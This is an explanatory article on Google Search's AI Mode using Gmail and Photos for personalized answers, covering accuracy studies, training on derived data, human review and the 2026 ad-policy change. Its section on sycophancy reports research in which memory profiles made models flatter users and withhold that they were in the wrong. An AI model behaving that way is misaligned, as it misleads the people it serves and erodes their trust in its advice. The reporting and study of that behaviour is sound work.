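Google has changed the models in AI Mode many times since. In May, Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced Gemini 3.5 Flash as the new default. Barry Schwartz of Search Engine Roundtable covered the later subscriber models in *Google Search's AI Mode Gains Gemini 4 Argon*, *Gemini 4 Carbon Now In Google Search AI Mode* and *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (all 2026).

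| Date | Model added to AI Mode | Role |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | Default |
| May 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Default |
| August 14 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Option in the menu |
| September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Option in the menu |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | Option for subscribers |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Option for subscribers |
| November 12 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Default |
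| December 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Option for subscribers |

As of early December, AI Mode runs on Gemini 4 Hydrogen unless the user picks another model. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that the change applied to all users. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday tasks. AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers can choose Neon or Carbon instead. According to *Google Brings Gemini 4 Neon to Search AI Mode* (Faisal, 2026), the menu recommends Neon for deeper analysis and Carbon for the most complex work.

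Hydrogen probably generates most personalized answers because it is the default. Google has confirmed that Personal Intelligence works with every model in the Gemini app's menu, but that doesn't mean it does in AI Mode.

Newer models could improve some steps more than others. Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) reports that Hydrogen is better at tool calling, which should help it write better requests to the engine. Packing is still needed because Neon's context window is one million tokens, the same size as Gemini 3's in January.

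## How good are the answers, and where do they go wrong?

Google hasn't published an accuracy figure for Personal Intelligence, either in AI Mode or in the Gemini app. In its January announcement, Google said internal testing showed the feature could be very helpful but could also make mistakes. In March, it wrote that people appreciated the tailored help. Neither statement included figures. There also appears to be no independent test of AI Mode with Gmail and Photos connected.

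The available evidence consists of Google's list of weaknesses, two writers' trials of the Gemini app, and studies of similar systems. It suggests that these systems can guess a person's tastes well. They are less reliable when an answer depends on several emails, and they often use irrelevant personal details.

### Google's eight known weaknesses

Venkatachary lists eight weaknesses in the Gemini app, with examples. The list doesn't cover AI Mode, but Google warned of similar mistakes, such as connecting unrelated topics, when it announced the feature there. Google explains only some of the causes, so the last column below is partly inference.

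| Weakness | Google's example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete information | A summary of last month's activities leaves out most of them | Retrieval: the search misses items, or the apps have no record of them |
| Treating a receipt as a completed act | Gemini recommends the next book in a series, although the person returned the first one | Retrieval: the search finds the order but not the return |
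| Missed life changes | Gemini suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner | Retrieval: many old emails mention the partner, and perhaps none mentions the breakup |
| Forgotten corrections | Gemini suggests a steakhouse a week after the person said they don't usually eat steak | Retrieval: the new search doesn't bring back the correction |
| Over-personalization | Gemini plans a trip to Australia around coffee shops | Reasoning: the model gives a real interest too much weight |
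| Taking another person's tastes for the user's | Gemini suggests heavy metal concerts because the person bought tickets for a brother | Reasoning: the model assumes people buy things for themselves |
| Mixed-up dates | Gemini says a graduate school deadline has passed when it is still to come | Reasoning: the model places an event wrongly in time |
| Misread relationships | Gemini takes a mother for a grandmother, or a sibling for a friend | Reasoning: the model guesses from ambiguous wording |

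It isn't always easy to tell retrieval errors from reasoning errors. The model may receive both the order and the return and still recommend the next book.

Google calls over-personalization "tunnel vision". In another of its examples, someone with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy, and the model considers only running socks. The model is right about the marathon, so there is no false fact to correct.

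Outdated facts are a different problem, and deleting old emails from consideration wouldn't solve it, because many old preferences are still accurate. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memories and Beyond*, propose scoring each fact about a person by how often it comes up, how long a period the mentions cover, and how recent the last one is. The recency score is:

recency = e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since the last mention, and τ controls how quickly the score falls. If τ is 180 days (an illustrative value), a preference last mentioned a week ago scores 0.96, and one last mentioned two years ago scores 0.02. This would help when someone was vegan two years ago but ate barbecue last week.

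This kind of scoring would help less after a divorce. A spouse of ten years would score close to 1 for both frequency and duration, and still score 0.72 for recency two months after the last mention. The system would need to give one email from a lawyer more weight than a decade of anniversary bookings. Google hasn't said whether it uses scoring of this kind.

### Finding and combining the right emails

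*According to Me* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published test to what AI Mode does with an inbox. Its dataset contains 6,741 emails, 3,759 photos and 533 videos, covering about four years, from real people who consented. Five annotators wrote 1,038 questions and marked the items needed to answer each one. Most questions need only one or two items, but a hard set of 25 questions needs an average of 6.3 per question.

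The scores below are out of 100, with partial credit for lists. The first two rows use the same small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Setup | Main set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen searches for the evidence | 51.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen receives the right evidence | 77.8 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the right evidence | 78.6 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5 receives the right evidence | 85.3 | 74.7 |

On the main set, Qwen loses about 27 points to imperfect retrieval and another 22 even with the right evidence. On the hard set, it loses 31 points to retrieval and 53 to mistakes in using the evidence, so with better search alone it would still get many of the hard questions wrong. The hard set has only 25 questions, each worth four points, so small differences between systems on it mean little.

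One of GPT-5's mistakes closely resembles Google's example of the returned book. Asked how much the person had paid for hotels on a trip to Portugal, GPT-5 answered €853.26, but the correct total was €842.97. It had both an early booking confirmation and the later invoice, and it used the confirmation. The difference is small, but the same mistake with a canceled booking could add the cost of an entire hotel stay to the total.

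Photos can mislead a model too. Someone asked for the name of a restaurant in Sligo, Ireland, where they had eaten beef and fish. GPT-5 answered "Pasha Kebab" because inaccurate location data had given one photo of the meal that label. The correct answer was Café Bohème, which was the label on another photo of the same meal.

These scores aren't estimates of AI Mode's accuracy. Google probably has much better retrieval than the small search model used here, and AI Mode now runs on newer models. The researchers also shortened and reworded the emails to protect privacy. But AI Mode probably also does worse when it has to combine more items, as planning a trip requires.

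Even a question about a single booking can get a wrong answer. Tremendous' *I Tested Google's New Personal Intelligence* (2026) describes an April test in which an investor asked the Gemini app about an upcoming flight to Tokyo. The app's answer named Japan Airlines and Narita airport, but the flight was with United and landed at Haneda. One trial can't show how often this happens, but the result is disappointing because Google Search began answering this kind of question from Gmail in 2013.

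### Ignoring irrelevant details

Language models tend to use a personal detail once they have it, even when they should ignore it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 953 pairs of a request and a preference. For example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for something to help them sleep. The model had to decide whether to ignore the preference, take it into account, or let it determine the answer.

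When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people did so 86% of the time. Four language models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even though they were instructed to judge whether each preference applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models do worse, but their results only partly support this. GPT-5 scored lower (12%) than the older GPT-4.1 (28%), but the smallest model scored lowest.

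A second benchmark, *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), checks whole answers for irrelevant personal references, repetition and excessive agreement. Its 1,700 tests were built from the long conversation histories of 20 people. Adding a memory system lowered the models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.6 out of 100 without memory, 52.1 with simple retrieval, and 33.1 with a more elaborate system called MemU.

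Hu and colleagues found problems in both retrieval and reasoning. The memory systems returned old material even when none of it was relevant to the question. The models then gave this material more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

There was also a tradeoff between recalling details about users and leaving them out when they weren't relevant. In a separate test of recall with GPT-4o-mini, a system called MEMOS answered 78% of questions correctly, compared with 49% for simple retrieval. But MEMOS did worse on over-personalization, scoring 41.9 to simple retrieval's 56.0. If Google improves the engine's recall without improving how it filters for relevance, tunnel vision could get worse.

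The form of the personal data seems to matter as well. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on 3,000 queries and scenarios. They compared a standing profile of ten traits, such as age, profession and health, with excerpts retrieved from earlier conversations. These are the results for two Gemini models, with higher scores being better:

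| Test | Model | No personal data | Profile | Retrieved excerpts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant details | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 79.8 | 100 | 79.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 | 10.7 | 98.6 | 21.5 |
| Including useful options | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.8 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 46.9 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 22.1 |
| Resisting flattery | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.8 | 59.5 | 41.4 | 14.9 |
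| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 0.9 | 44.8 | 0.4 |

A near-perfect score for avoiding irrelevant details is unsurprising when the model has no personal data to mention, so it is more useful to compare the profile with the excerpts. The profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro bring up irrelevant details constantly, while the excerpts had almost no effect. AI Mode may therefore bring up fewer irrelevant details if it mostly retrieves a few emails for each question than if it relies on a general summary of the person. Google hasn't said how much it uses each.

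Wang and colleagues also tried a simple fix, in which the model first checks whether the personal data is needed. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 21.5 to 81.0. Its score for including useful options rose only from 22.1 to 36.3, still about half its score without personal data. A model can apparently stop mentioning someone's profession and still leave out options that don't seem to suit it.

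### Health and other sensitive subjects

Under Google's rule for sensitive data, the model "aims to avoid" making assumptions about subjects such as a user's health unless the user asks, according to Venkatachary. So it should give the date of a clinic appointment when asked, but shouldn't guess at an illness from the appointment and recommend restaurants to suit it.

This is a goal, and Google hasn't published a test of how often the model meets it. The paper also doesn't list which subjects besides health count as sensitive. The rule is reasonable, but it means that someone whose nut allergy appears only in an email from a doctor can't assume AI Mode will take it into account. It's safer for them to mention the allergy in the question and check with the restaurant.

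Health information can also affect an answer without appearing in it, so checking only whether an answer mentions someone's health would miss this effect. When Wang and colleagues tested models that had this information in a profile, physical health, gender and age were among the traits that influenced which useful options the models left out. Those models weren't necessarily following a rule like Google's.

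### Telling people what they want to hear

Personal data can increase a model's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter or agree with people too much. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without the students' data.

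The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Without personal data, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any wrongdoing 30% of the time. A memory profile made from the student's chats raised that rate by 45 percentage points, while the chats alone raised it by only 12. Unrelated conversations of the same length raised it by 9, so the length of the input may explain much of the 12-point increase. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the chats or the profile, which suggests the problem is avoidable.

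*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares three memory systems with plain chat history across five models and finds more sycophancy with the memory systems. A substantial part of the increase comes from the step that extracts memories from the conversation. Google's context packing also condenses personal data, so it could have a similar effect, although a summary of hotel bookings gives the model much less to flatter than a summary of someone's opinions.

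The risk is probably low when someone asks AI Mode for a flight time. It is higher for questions like "Was I wrong to skip my cousin's wedding?" or "Can I afford this camera?", where people may hope for a particular answer. AI Mode's web links may help with the camera's price, but they can't settle whether the person should buy it.

### Does it save effort or find new things?

Google's main claims are that the feature saves people from repeatedly explaining their plans and preferences, and that it helps them discover things they wouldn't have found themselves. Its example of a discovery is Stein's sneakers, but this is weak evidence because he runs the product and had just bought from the same brand.

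The best independent evidence that the answers are good comes from the Gemini app. In *Gemini with Personal Intelligence is awfully familiar*, Johnson (2026) tested it for The Verge and found its book recommendations "annoyingly spot-on". When she asked for neighborhoods to photograph, Gemini left out Ballard, a part of Seattle, because it had worked out that she once lived there. It also helped her plan her yard work, added reminders to her calendar and wrote a shopping list.

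The details were worse. Gemini put a restaurant in the wrong neighborhood, sent Johnson to a nonexistent branch of a cafe, and recommended a T-shirt shop that Google Maps showed as closed. It also suggested a bike route with a left turn across several lanes of a busy road. She wrote that the checking and reprompting began to feel like more work than it was worth. Most of these mistakes were about places rather than about her, so AI Mode might do better because it searches the web and Google's own data, though her test doesn't show whether it does.

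A few such errors are enough to cancel out the time saved. If personal data saves someone 15 seconds of typing per answer and a wrong detail wastes ten minutes, they lose time overall if more than one answer in 40 has such an error. The feature makes more sense for suggestions that are easy to check, such as books, than for directions to a shop across town.

Personalized answers aren't always better than generic ones, even when the personal details are relevant. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) studied 550 conversations from 50 real users. In the final stage, five models wrote personalized answers using details that human judges had already chosen as relevant. The judges rated 54.6% of these answers as no better than generic ones. The best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only slightly better than neutral on average, and personalization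 made the answers from Google's open model Gemma 4 worse.

Three people other than the users judged the answers, so they may have missed the value of a recommendation that only the user would recognize as a good fit. Language models acting as judges gave personalized answers higher ratings than the human judges did, so a company that relied on automated ratings could overestimate how much the feature helps.

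Zhou and colleagues come closer to testing discovery. They collected photos and videos from seven people, wrote 1,629 questions about them, and had the same people check the answers to questions about their habits and preferences. Some questions asked a model to rank several options in the order the person would prefer. The models and memory systems consistently did worse at predicting choices than at recalling facts. The models included Gemini 3 Flash, AI Mode's default in January, but the study gave them captioned histories and did not run them through Google's engine.

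Matching a person's old preferences can also get in the way of finding new things. With both kinds of personal data, Gemini 2.5 Pro included 22.1% of the options that Wang and colleagues had identified as useful to the person, down from 71.3% without personal data. Recommendations are meant to narrow the options somewhat, and few people want 20 suggestions. AI Mode also searches the web, which may add options the model wouldn't produce on its own. But a person who gets five good suggestions can't tell whether the model left out a better one.

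### Seeing and correcting the personalization

AI Mode gives people some ways to see when it uses their data. At the January launch, 9to5Google's *AI Mode rolling out Personal Intelligence to make Google Search ‘uniquely yours’* reported that AI Mode displays "Checking Connected Apps" and "Applying Personal Intelligence" while it works. The answer includes citations with Gmail and Google Photos icons. A "Try without personalization" option at the end produces a new answer without the personal data.

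The icons are most useful when AI Mode has used the wrong item. If a Gmail icon appears next to a list of heavy metal concerts, the user may realize that the list is based on tickets they bought for their brother. The icons can't show that the search missed an email, such as one confirming a book return.

"Try without personalization" is better for detecting tunnel vision. The person planning a trip to Australia could compare the two itineraries and see that only one is full of coffee shops. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a small difference between the two may have nothing to do with personal data.

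To correct a mistake, the user can reply to the answer. They can also give it a thumbs down, which sends feedback to Google but doesn't fix the answer. A reply should work well for the rest of the conversation because it stays in the model's context, but it may not last beyond that. In Google's steakhouse example, the correction was lost within a week. Venkatachary writes that this happens more often with ambiguous prompts, so "Remember that I don't eat meat" is probably a better correction than "I'm not really in the mood for steak".

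The promised "Personalization" icon should make mistakes easier to find. Newsroom America reports that it will appear below any tailored response, but there is no sign that it had arrived by early December. Until it does, people can investigate what shaped an answer by checking the citations, comparing the answer with the unpersonalized version, or asking AI Mode. Asking AI Mode is the least reliable option, because a model's explanation of its own answer can also be wrong.

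## What does Google read, keep and train on?

When AI Mode uses an email to answer a question, Google may save information from the email in the person's search history, show it to human reviewers and train AI models on it. Google trains on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that its systems make from the emails, files and photos relevant to a question. Google says it doesn't train directly on the inbox, but the summary of a short email can be the whole email.

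On November 30, 2026, Google announced a setting that lets people refuse AI training without giving up their search history. The setting is probably meant to cover data newly derived from connected apps, but Google's wording doesn't make this certain.

### The path of one email

Suppose Maya has connected Gmail to Search, and her sister Ana emails her, "My scan is Friday at 9, so dinner Saturday? Somewhere near your hotel." Maya then asks AI Mode where the two of them should eat on Saturday. Each step is consistent with Google's help pages.

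1. Maya's permission lets Search look in her Gmail. She gave it when she connected the app.
2. AI Mode searches the inbox and finds Ana's email and a hotel confirmation.
3. Google's systems condense both. The confirmation might become one line with an address and dates. Ana's email is so short that the summary may be the whole message, including the scan.
4. The model recommends restaurants near the hotel.
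5. Google saves the exchange in Maya's Search Services History. According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, this history can include AI Mode's answers and "data from apps you connect to Search services".
6. A human reviewer may see the exchange and the derived data. Google selects only a subset for review.
7. Google may train its generative models on Maya's question, the answer, the derived data and information about how the model produced the answer. It keeps training data for up to four years.

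Google needs only the first four steps to answer Maya. Saving the history partly benefits her, since she can return to the conversation later, but review and training mainly help Google improve its products.

Google also encrypts data "at rest" (in storage) by default, according to Venkatachary. When data moves between Google's systems, the company protects it with Application Layer Transport Security, its own method for encrypting traffic between servers and checking that each one is genuine. Encryption helps protect the data from someone who steals a disk or taps a cable, but it doesn't limit what Google does with Ana's email, because Google's software has to decrypt the message to summarize it.

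### What "directly" means

In its January launch post, Google wrote that AI Mode "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library". It said training uses "limited info", such as prompts and the model's responses. Google used nearly the same language in March, when it made the feature free in the US.

The April copy of the help page on connecting apps has a longer list, which adds summaries, excerpts, inferences and "generated media", presumably things like pictures that Google's AI makes from someone's photos. The page's warning about short emails applies to any email or file that is "brief or particularly relevant" to the question, though Google doesn't define "brief".

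The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because the launch post offers prompts and responses only as examples. The word "directly" rules out training on the inbox itself, or on the original pictures and audio from the photo library, but still allows training on what Google's systems write about them. Google wouldn't train on a picture of Maya's son at the beach, but it could train on a description such as "boy with a cast on his left arm". The distinction mostly disappears for Ana's email, because a summary that repeats it word for word would bring the email's own text into training.

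The limit still matters. Suppose Maya has 50,000 emails in her inbox and AI Mode uses 20 of them for each personal question. If she asked five such questions a week, it would use at most 5,200 emails in a year, or about 10% of the inbox, and fewer if it used some of them more than once. The rest would stay out of training unless Google also makes a general summary of the inbox. But the emails it used would be the ones that reveal the most about her trips, her purchases and the people she asks about.

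Google disclosed the broader rule early, at least for the Gemini app, in Venkatachary's January paper, which lists summaries, excerpts and inferences as training data. But someone who read only the launch post could easily misunderstand, and at least one news outlet did. BGR's *Say Goodbye To Generic Results* left out the word "directly" and told readers that Google would not use the personal data in connected apps to train future Gemini models.

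The April promise also covers only Workspace apps and Google Photos. Google Wallet, which AI Mode began connecting to in November, is neither, so it's unclear from the promise whether Google can train directly on someone's card spending.

### One permission for all of Search

When a user connects Gmail to get better suggestions from AI Mode, the permission also covers the other Search services, such as Maps, Translate and Discover (the feed of articles in the Google app). The setup page doesn't offer a way to allow AI Mode alone.

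None of Google's examples shows Translate reading someone's email, and it may not do so even though it has permission. But the list of services that use the data has already grown, and by November it included Ask Maps, a Google Maps feature that answers questions about places in conversation.

Maya's permission may also extend to more of her files, because Google plans to add Drive to the "Workspace" connection. Someone who connected Workspace in January to share their hotel bookings may already have agreed to share a Drive folder of contracts and tax returns. Google could ask for permission again when it adds Drive, and I think it should.

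According to *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?* (Shah, 2026), disconnecting Gmail from Search does not disconnect it from the Gemini app, so people who want neither product to read their email have to change two settings.

People can upload a single document to AI Mode without giving it access to their whole inbox. Depending on their settings, Google may still use the upload for training and to improve its services, with the help of human reviewers.

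### What human reviewers see

Some of Google's reviewers work for outside companies, which Google calls "trained service providers". Reviewers judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, which Google uses to improve its models. They also help with debugging and safety.

Reviewers may see the user's question, AI Mode's answer, and data derived from emails and files. For photos, they may see summaries, inferences and generated media, but Google says they don't view pictures from the user's library except in cases of abuse or harm, or when the user submits feedback. A thumbs down on an answer that used family photos could therefore let a reviewer look at those photos.

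Except when it is dealing with abuse or harm, Google disconnects an exchange from the user's account and tries to reduce the personal information in it before reviewers at outside companies see it. *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* describes automatic filters that remove "a broad range" of identifying or sensitive details. Google also says it will ask permission before giving these companies media from someone's history, such as an uploaded image or a voice recording.

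Removing Maya's name and account from the exchange wouldn't make it anonymous. "My scan is Friday at 9" contains no name, so a filter would have to recognize it as health information. Someone who knew the family might also identify them from the hotel and the dates. Google says it is constantly improving the filters but doesn't say how often they miss something. Google also describes these protections only for outside reviewers, so it's unclear whether its own employees see the exchange with the same information removed.

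Google tells people not to connect apps that contain "personal or confidential information" they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Few people could follow this advice and still use the feature, because almost every inbox contains something confidential. The setup page has one switch for Workspace, with no option to exclude emails from a doctor or a sister.

### Why deleting the email isn't enough

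If Maya later disconnects Gmail or deletes Ana's email, her Search Services History stays the same, and Google can continue to train on it. Shah found that Google warns people about this kind of leftover data when they disconnect an app. *Google makes a privacy policy exception* (Sood, 2026) also cautions that saved data may outlast both the connection and the original email or photo.

Each of Maya's options removes something different:

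| Action | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the email in Gmail | Removes the original | Anything from it in Search Services History |
| Disconnect Workspace from Search | Stops Search from reading Gmail for new answers | The email, the history and the Gemini app's access |
| Turn off Personalized Recommendations | Stops most tailoring of results | The history |
| Turn off Search Services History | Stops Google from saving new activity to the account or training on it, unless the user gives feedback | Past history the user hasn't deleted |
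| Delete Search Services History | Removes the saved exchange from the account | The email, and probably any copy already set aside for training |

To remove Ana's message from everything she can control, Maya would have to delete both the email and the history. Google says the Gemini app may still find information in an old chat after someone disconnects the app it came from, or in the connected app after they delete the chat. Gemini may also continue to use an email for several days after its owner deletes it.

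It's unclear how much of an email the history contains. On a general privacy page from August, Google says that My Activity, where people view their history, "doesn't store content or files like documents, emails, or photos". This is hard to reconcile with a history that can include data from connected apps, or with a summary that can be the whole email. Perhaps Google means that it doesn't save the email as a separate item. In that case, the history could still contain Ana's words, because it includes AI Mode's answer.

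People can choose how long Google keeps their history, but this doesn't seem to control the copies it uses for training. If someone has their history deleted automatically after three months, Google could still keep a training copy for up to four years. They probably couldn't have that copy removed, because Google has already unlinked it from their account. A model trained on the text also retains whatever it learned.

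### From April to November

*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), an article by the Taiwan-based community behind anoni.net, describes the same help page as of November 1, when it looked somewhat different.

| Subject | April 15 | November 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | The US, in English | Many more, including Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Training | Derived data, which may include whole emails | The same |
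| Human review | Data that AI Mode processes | Data that AI Mode and Ask Maps process |
| Drive | Promised | Still not available |
| Advertising | Not covered | An answer on how Google may use derived data for ads |

The training rule hardly changed, but it now applied to far more people.

### Refusing training while keeping history

Before the November announcement, people who used Personal Intelligence in AI Mode could refuse training only by turning off their search history. Google requires that history for connected apps, so Maya had to accept training or give up the feature.

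Most of the public anger was about ordinary searches. Over the summer, Google emailed users about new history settings that allowed it to train models on their activity in Search, Maps, Flights and other services. *Google to stop blocking search history* (Smalley, 2026) reports that many people missed the email, whose subject line didn't mention AI. Euronews (2026) noted in July that the new policy excluded Google Photos. However, if people connect their photo library to Search, Google can train on descriptions of the pictures.

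Google reversed its position in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Google AI Training Opt-Out for Search History* (2026) quotes the central sentence, which says users can keep their history on and opt out of having their "future activity in Search services" used to train generative AI models. The sentence doesn't mention connected apps, Gmail, or summaries and inferences.

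The opt-out may or may not cover summaries of Maya's emails. Google's help page on Search Services History lists data from connected apps as part of what users' Search activity can contain. If "activity" means the same thing in the announcement, the opt-out covers the summaries. But the page on connecting apps has its own training terms, and the April copy presents not connecting as the way to avoid them, so Google could treat the two kinds of training separately.

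The first reading seems more likely to me, because Google would struggle to defend a switch that stopped training on Maya's question but not on her sister's email. Still, she shouldn't rely on that reading until Google confirms it. Smalley is similarly unsure which services the control covers, since Google names only Search, Maps and Shopping.

The control also has some clearer limits. It applies only to future activity, so Maya would have to delete her old history separately. The announcement is about training, but Google also uses human reviewers for debugging and safety, so a person may still read the exchange even if she opts out. Many people can't use the control yet, though it will arrive worldwide over the coming months, according to *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026). Google recently announced a similar setting for the Gemini app.

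### Did everyone agree to this?

Google says in its defense that people choose to connect their apps and can change their minds. Woodward adds that the data "already lives at Google securely", so users don't have to send anything sensitive to another company. This is a good argument for choosing Google over a competitor, since giving a second company access to an inbox creates a new risk. It is a less convincing defense of training, because Maya let Google store her email so that she could read it, and training a model on it is a different use. Ending Google's access, which she can do at any time, also wouldn't undo training that has already happened.

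Critics doubt that people know what they are choosing. Sood argues that anyone who shares years of emails and photos should know exactly what they have agreed to. Shah writes that most people wouldn't have accepted Google's new advertising terms if the company had asked them. Both were responding to the change in advertising, but their objection applies at least as well to training, since Google mentioned derived data in a help page and not in its launch post.

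The critics' case is supported by the summer email, since people can easily miss a notice like this, and by Google's decision to carry over people's old history settings instead of asking them again. In August, a class-action law firm said it was investigating whether Google had trained on people's search histories without their affirmative consent. Google's defense is stronger for connected apps, because every user had to turn them on.

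When Maya connects her account, Google could ask her separately whether it may train on summaries of her emails, and let her use the feature if she says no. That would resolve much of this dispute. The new opt-out suggests this is feasible, since Google plans to let people keep their history without contributing to training.

But even a clear question to Maya wouldn't give Ana a choice, though Ana wrote the email and the health information is hers. She may not have a Google Account. Information about other people also helps make the feature useful. Google offers insights about the user's relationships and "people in your world" on its help page for the Gemini app.

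Anyone who sends an email risks the recipient forwarding it or pasting it into a chatbot, as Google could point out. But a person who forwards a message has usually read it and decided to share it. Maya asked about dinner, and Google's software picked out Ana's email from thousands of others. I find this objection the hardest to answer because Google can't fix the problem by explaining the feature better to Maya. Ana would still depend on Google's filters and on settings that only her sister can change.

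## Can connected emails and photos shape the ads people see?

Yes, they can if the person has connected Gmail or Google Photos to Search. In October 2026, Google changed its privacy policy so that Search can use some of what it takes from connected apps to personalize ads. For everyone else, Google keeps its earlier promise not to personalize ads using the contents of their Gmail, Photos or Drive.

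Google says it won't base ads "directly" on people's inboxes or photo libraries, but it may use the summaries, excerpts and inferences that its systems make from them. The rule for AI training is very similar.

### The promise from 2017

Google used to scan messages in free Gmail accounts to choose ads. According to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026), the scanning led to lawsuits and steady criticism from privacy advocates. In June 2017, Google promised that the content of consumer inboxes "will not be used or scanned for any ads personalization", as quoted in MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026). Gmail kept showing ads, but Google chose them using other data, such as people's searches and YouTube activity.

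Google repeated the promise in broader terms at its I/O conference in 2021. Google's *Ads that respect your privacy* quotes Jen Fitzpatrick, a senior vice president, saying that the company never uses what people store in "apps like Gmail, Google Photos, and Drive" for advertising. The privacy policy still contained a similar sentence when Google launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026.

In March, Google said people who had turned on Personal Intelligence wouldn't see ads in AI Mode for now, though it expected to show them ads later. Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails*, published months later, reports that a journalist asked whether Google was using the feature to target ads elsewhere, such as in ordinary searches. Google spokesperson Allie Bodack replied, "that's not the case today."

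The article also pointed out that Google could keep its promise about Gmail and still have information from Gmail in a record it used for advertising. One of Google's support pages already said that a person's saved search history helps tailor their ads, and that history could include AI Mode answers based on email.

### What changed on October 16

Google's current *Privacy Policy* took effect on October 16, 2026. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) quotes the main sentence before and after the change, and *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* describes two other edits.

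| Subject | Before October 16 | Since October 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Photos and Drive | No "personalized ads based on your content from Drive, Gmail, or Photos" | The same, "unless you choose to make data from these services available" to Google services with personalized ads |
| What Google bases ads on | "interests and activity" | "interests, activity, or personalized content from Google services" |
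| Apps connected to Search | No sentence about ads | Search may process some of the data to personalize content, including ads |

The edit in the second row seems to let Google base an ad on an AI Mode answer that draws on someone's hotel booking, since such an answer is presumably "personalized content".

In the policy's example of the new rule, someone asks Search about a recent hotel booking, and Search uses the details in their email to suggest things to do nearby. The example contains no ad and doesn't show how the booking might lead to one.

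Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* is more confusing, and would mislead someone who read only the list of privacy promises at the top. One of those promises is that personal data in Photos "is never used for ads". Further down, the page makes an exception for people who make that data available to services that support ads, such as by connecting Photos to Search.

Android Authority published Sood's report on October 23, a week after the policy took effect. The Verge reported the same day that people who had already connected Gmail or Photos to AI Mode might now see ads based on their emails and photos. Some of them had connected those apps almost nine months earlier, when the policy still ruled this out. Google's exception depends on what people "choose", but these users had connected their apps to get better answers, under different terms. Shah's criticism that most people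 wouldn't have accepted the ad clause if Google had asked applies most strongly to them.

TechSpot writes that this appears to be the first time since 2017 that the policy has allowed inbox content to play any part in ads.

### From a booking email to an ad

Google responded to the coverage in a statement that Ars Technica published in full. The company said that connecting apps is opt-in and that ads would continue to reflect the person's query, the context of the response and their interests, but wouldn't be based directly on their Gmail inbox or Photos library.

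Google's help page on connecting apps to Search is more informative. As of November 1, it repeated the line about "directly", then said that Search may refer to summaries, excerpts and inferences from these apps to personalize the user's experience. It added, "That same info may be used to show you ads".

Suppose Maya gets an email from her sister about dinner and a hotel confirmation for the same trip. Under these rules, the hotel confirmation could lead to an ad in two ways.

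1. The confirmation arrives in Gmail. If Maya hadn't connected Gmail to Search, Google's old promise would cover it.
2. She has connected Gmail, and she asks AI Mode where to have dinner on Saturday.
3. Google's systems find the confirmation and condense it to an address and two dates.
4. AI Mode recommends restaurants near the hotel. One of them could be a paid listing, chosen because it suits the answer.
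5. Google saves the exchange in Maya's Search Services History. Later, it could use that history to show her an ad for a museum in the same city, perhaps in an ordinary search.

Google's pages describe the retrieval, the summary and the saved history. The two ads are inferred from what the policy permits, and Google hasn't published an example of either.

The ad in step 4 is plausible because AI Mode already shows ads in its answers. MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) reported in May that paid listings tagged "Sponsored" were appearing among the ordinary recommendations in AI-written answers. By late October, according to TechSpot, Google had started testing ads in AI Mode for people with Personal Intelligence turned on, so the ad-free period it described in March was ending.

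When Gmail is connected, the software decides which details to add to Maya's question, and she may not notice that it has added any. If she had typed the hotel's name herself, she might have seen the same restaurant ad as in step 4, and nobody would have said that Google was advertising from her email. Google could fairly argue that the ad is therefore nothing new, but in that case Maya would have chosen to give Google the name.

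Inferences can also go well beyond what people would type. Fast Company Middle East reports that when David Pierce of The Verge tested Spark, a Google AI agent, it used his Gmail to identify his wife's food preferences, his two children's ages, and the names of everyone in the family. Spark is a separate product, and the test wasn't about ads. But a child's age is the sort of fact a toy company would pay to target ads by, and it could easily appear in a summary answering a question about family activities.

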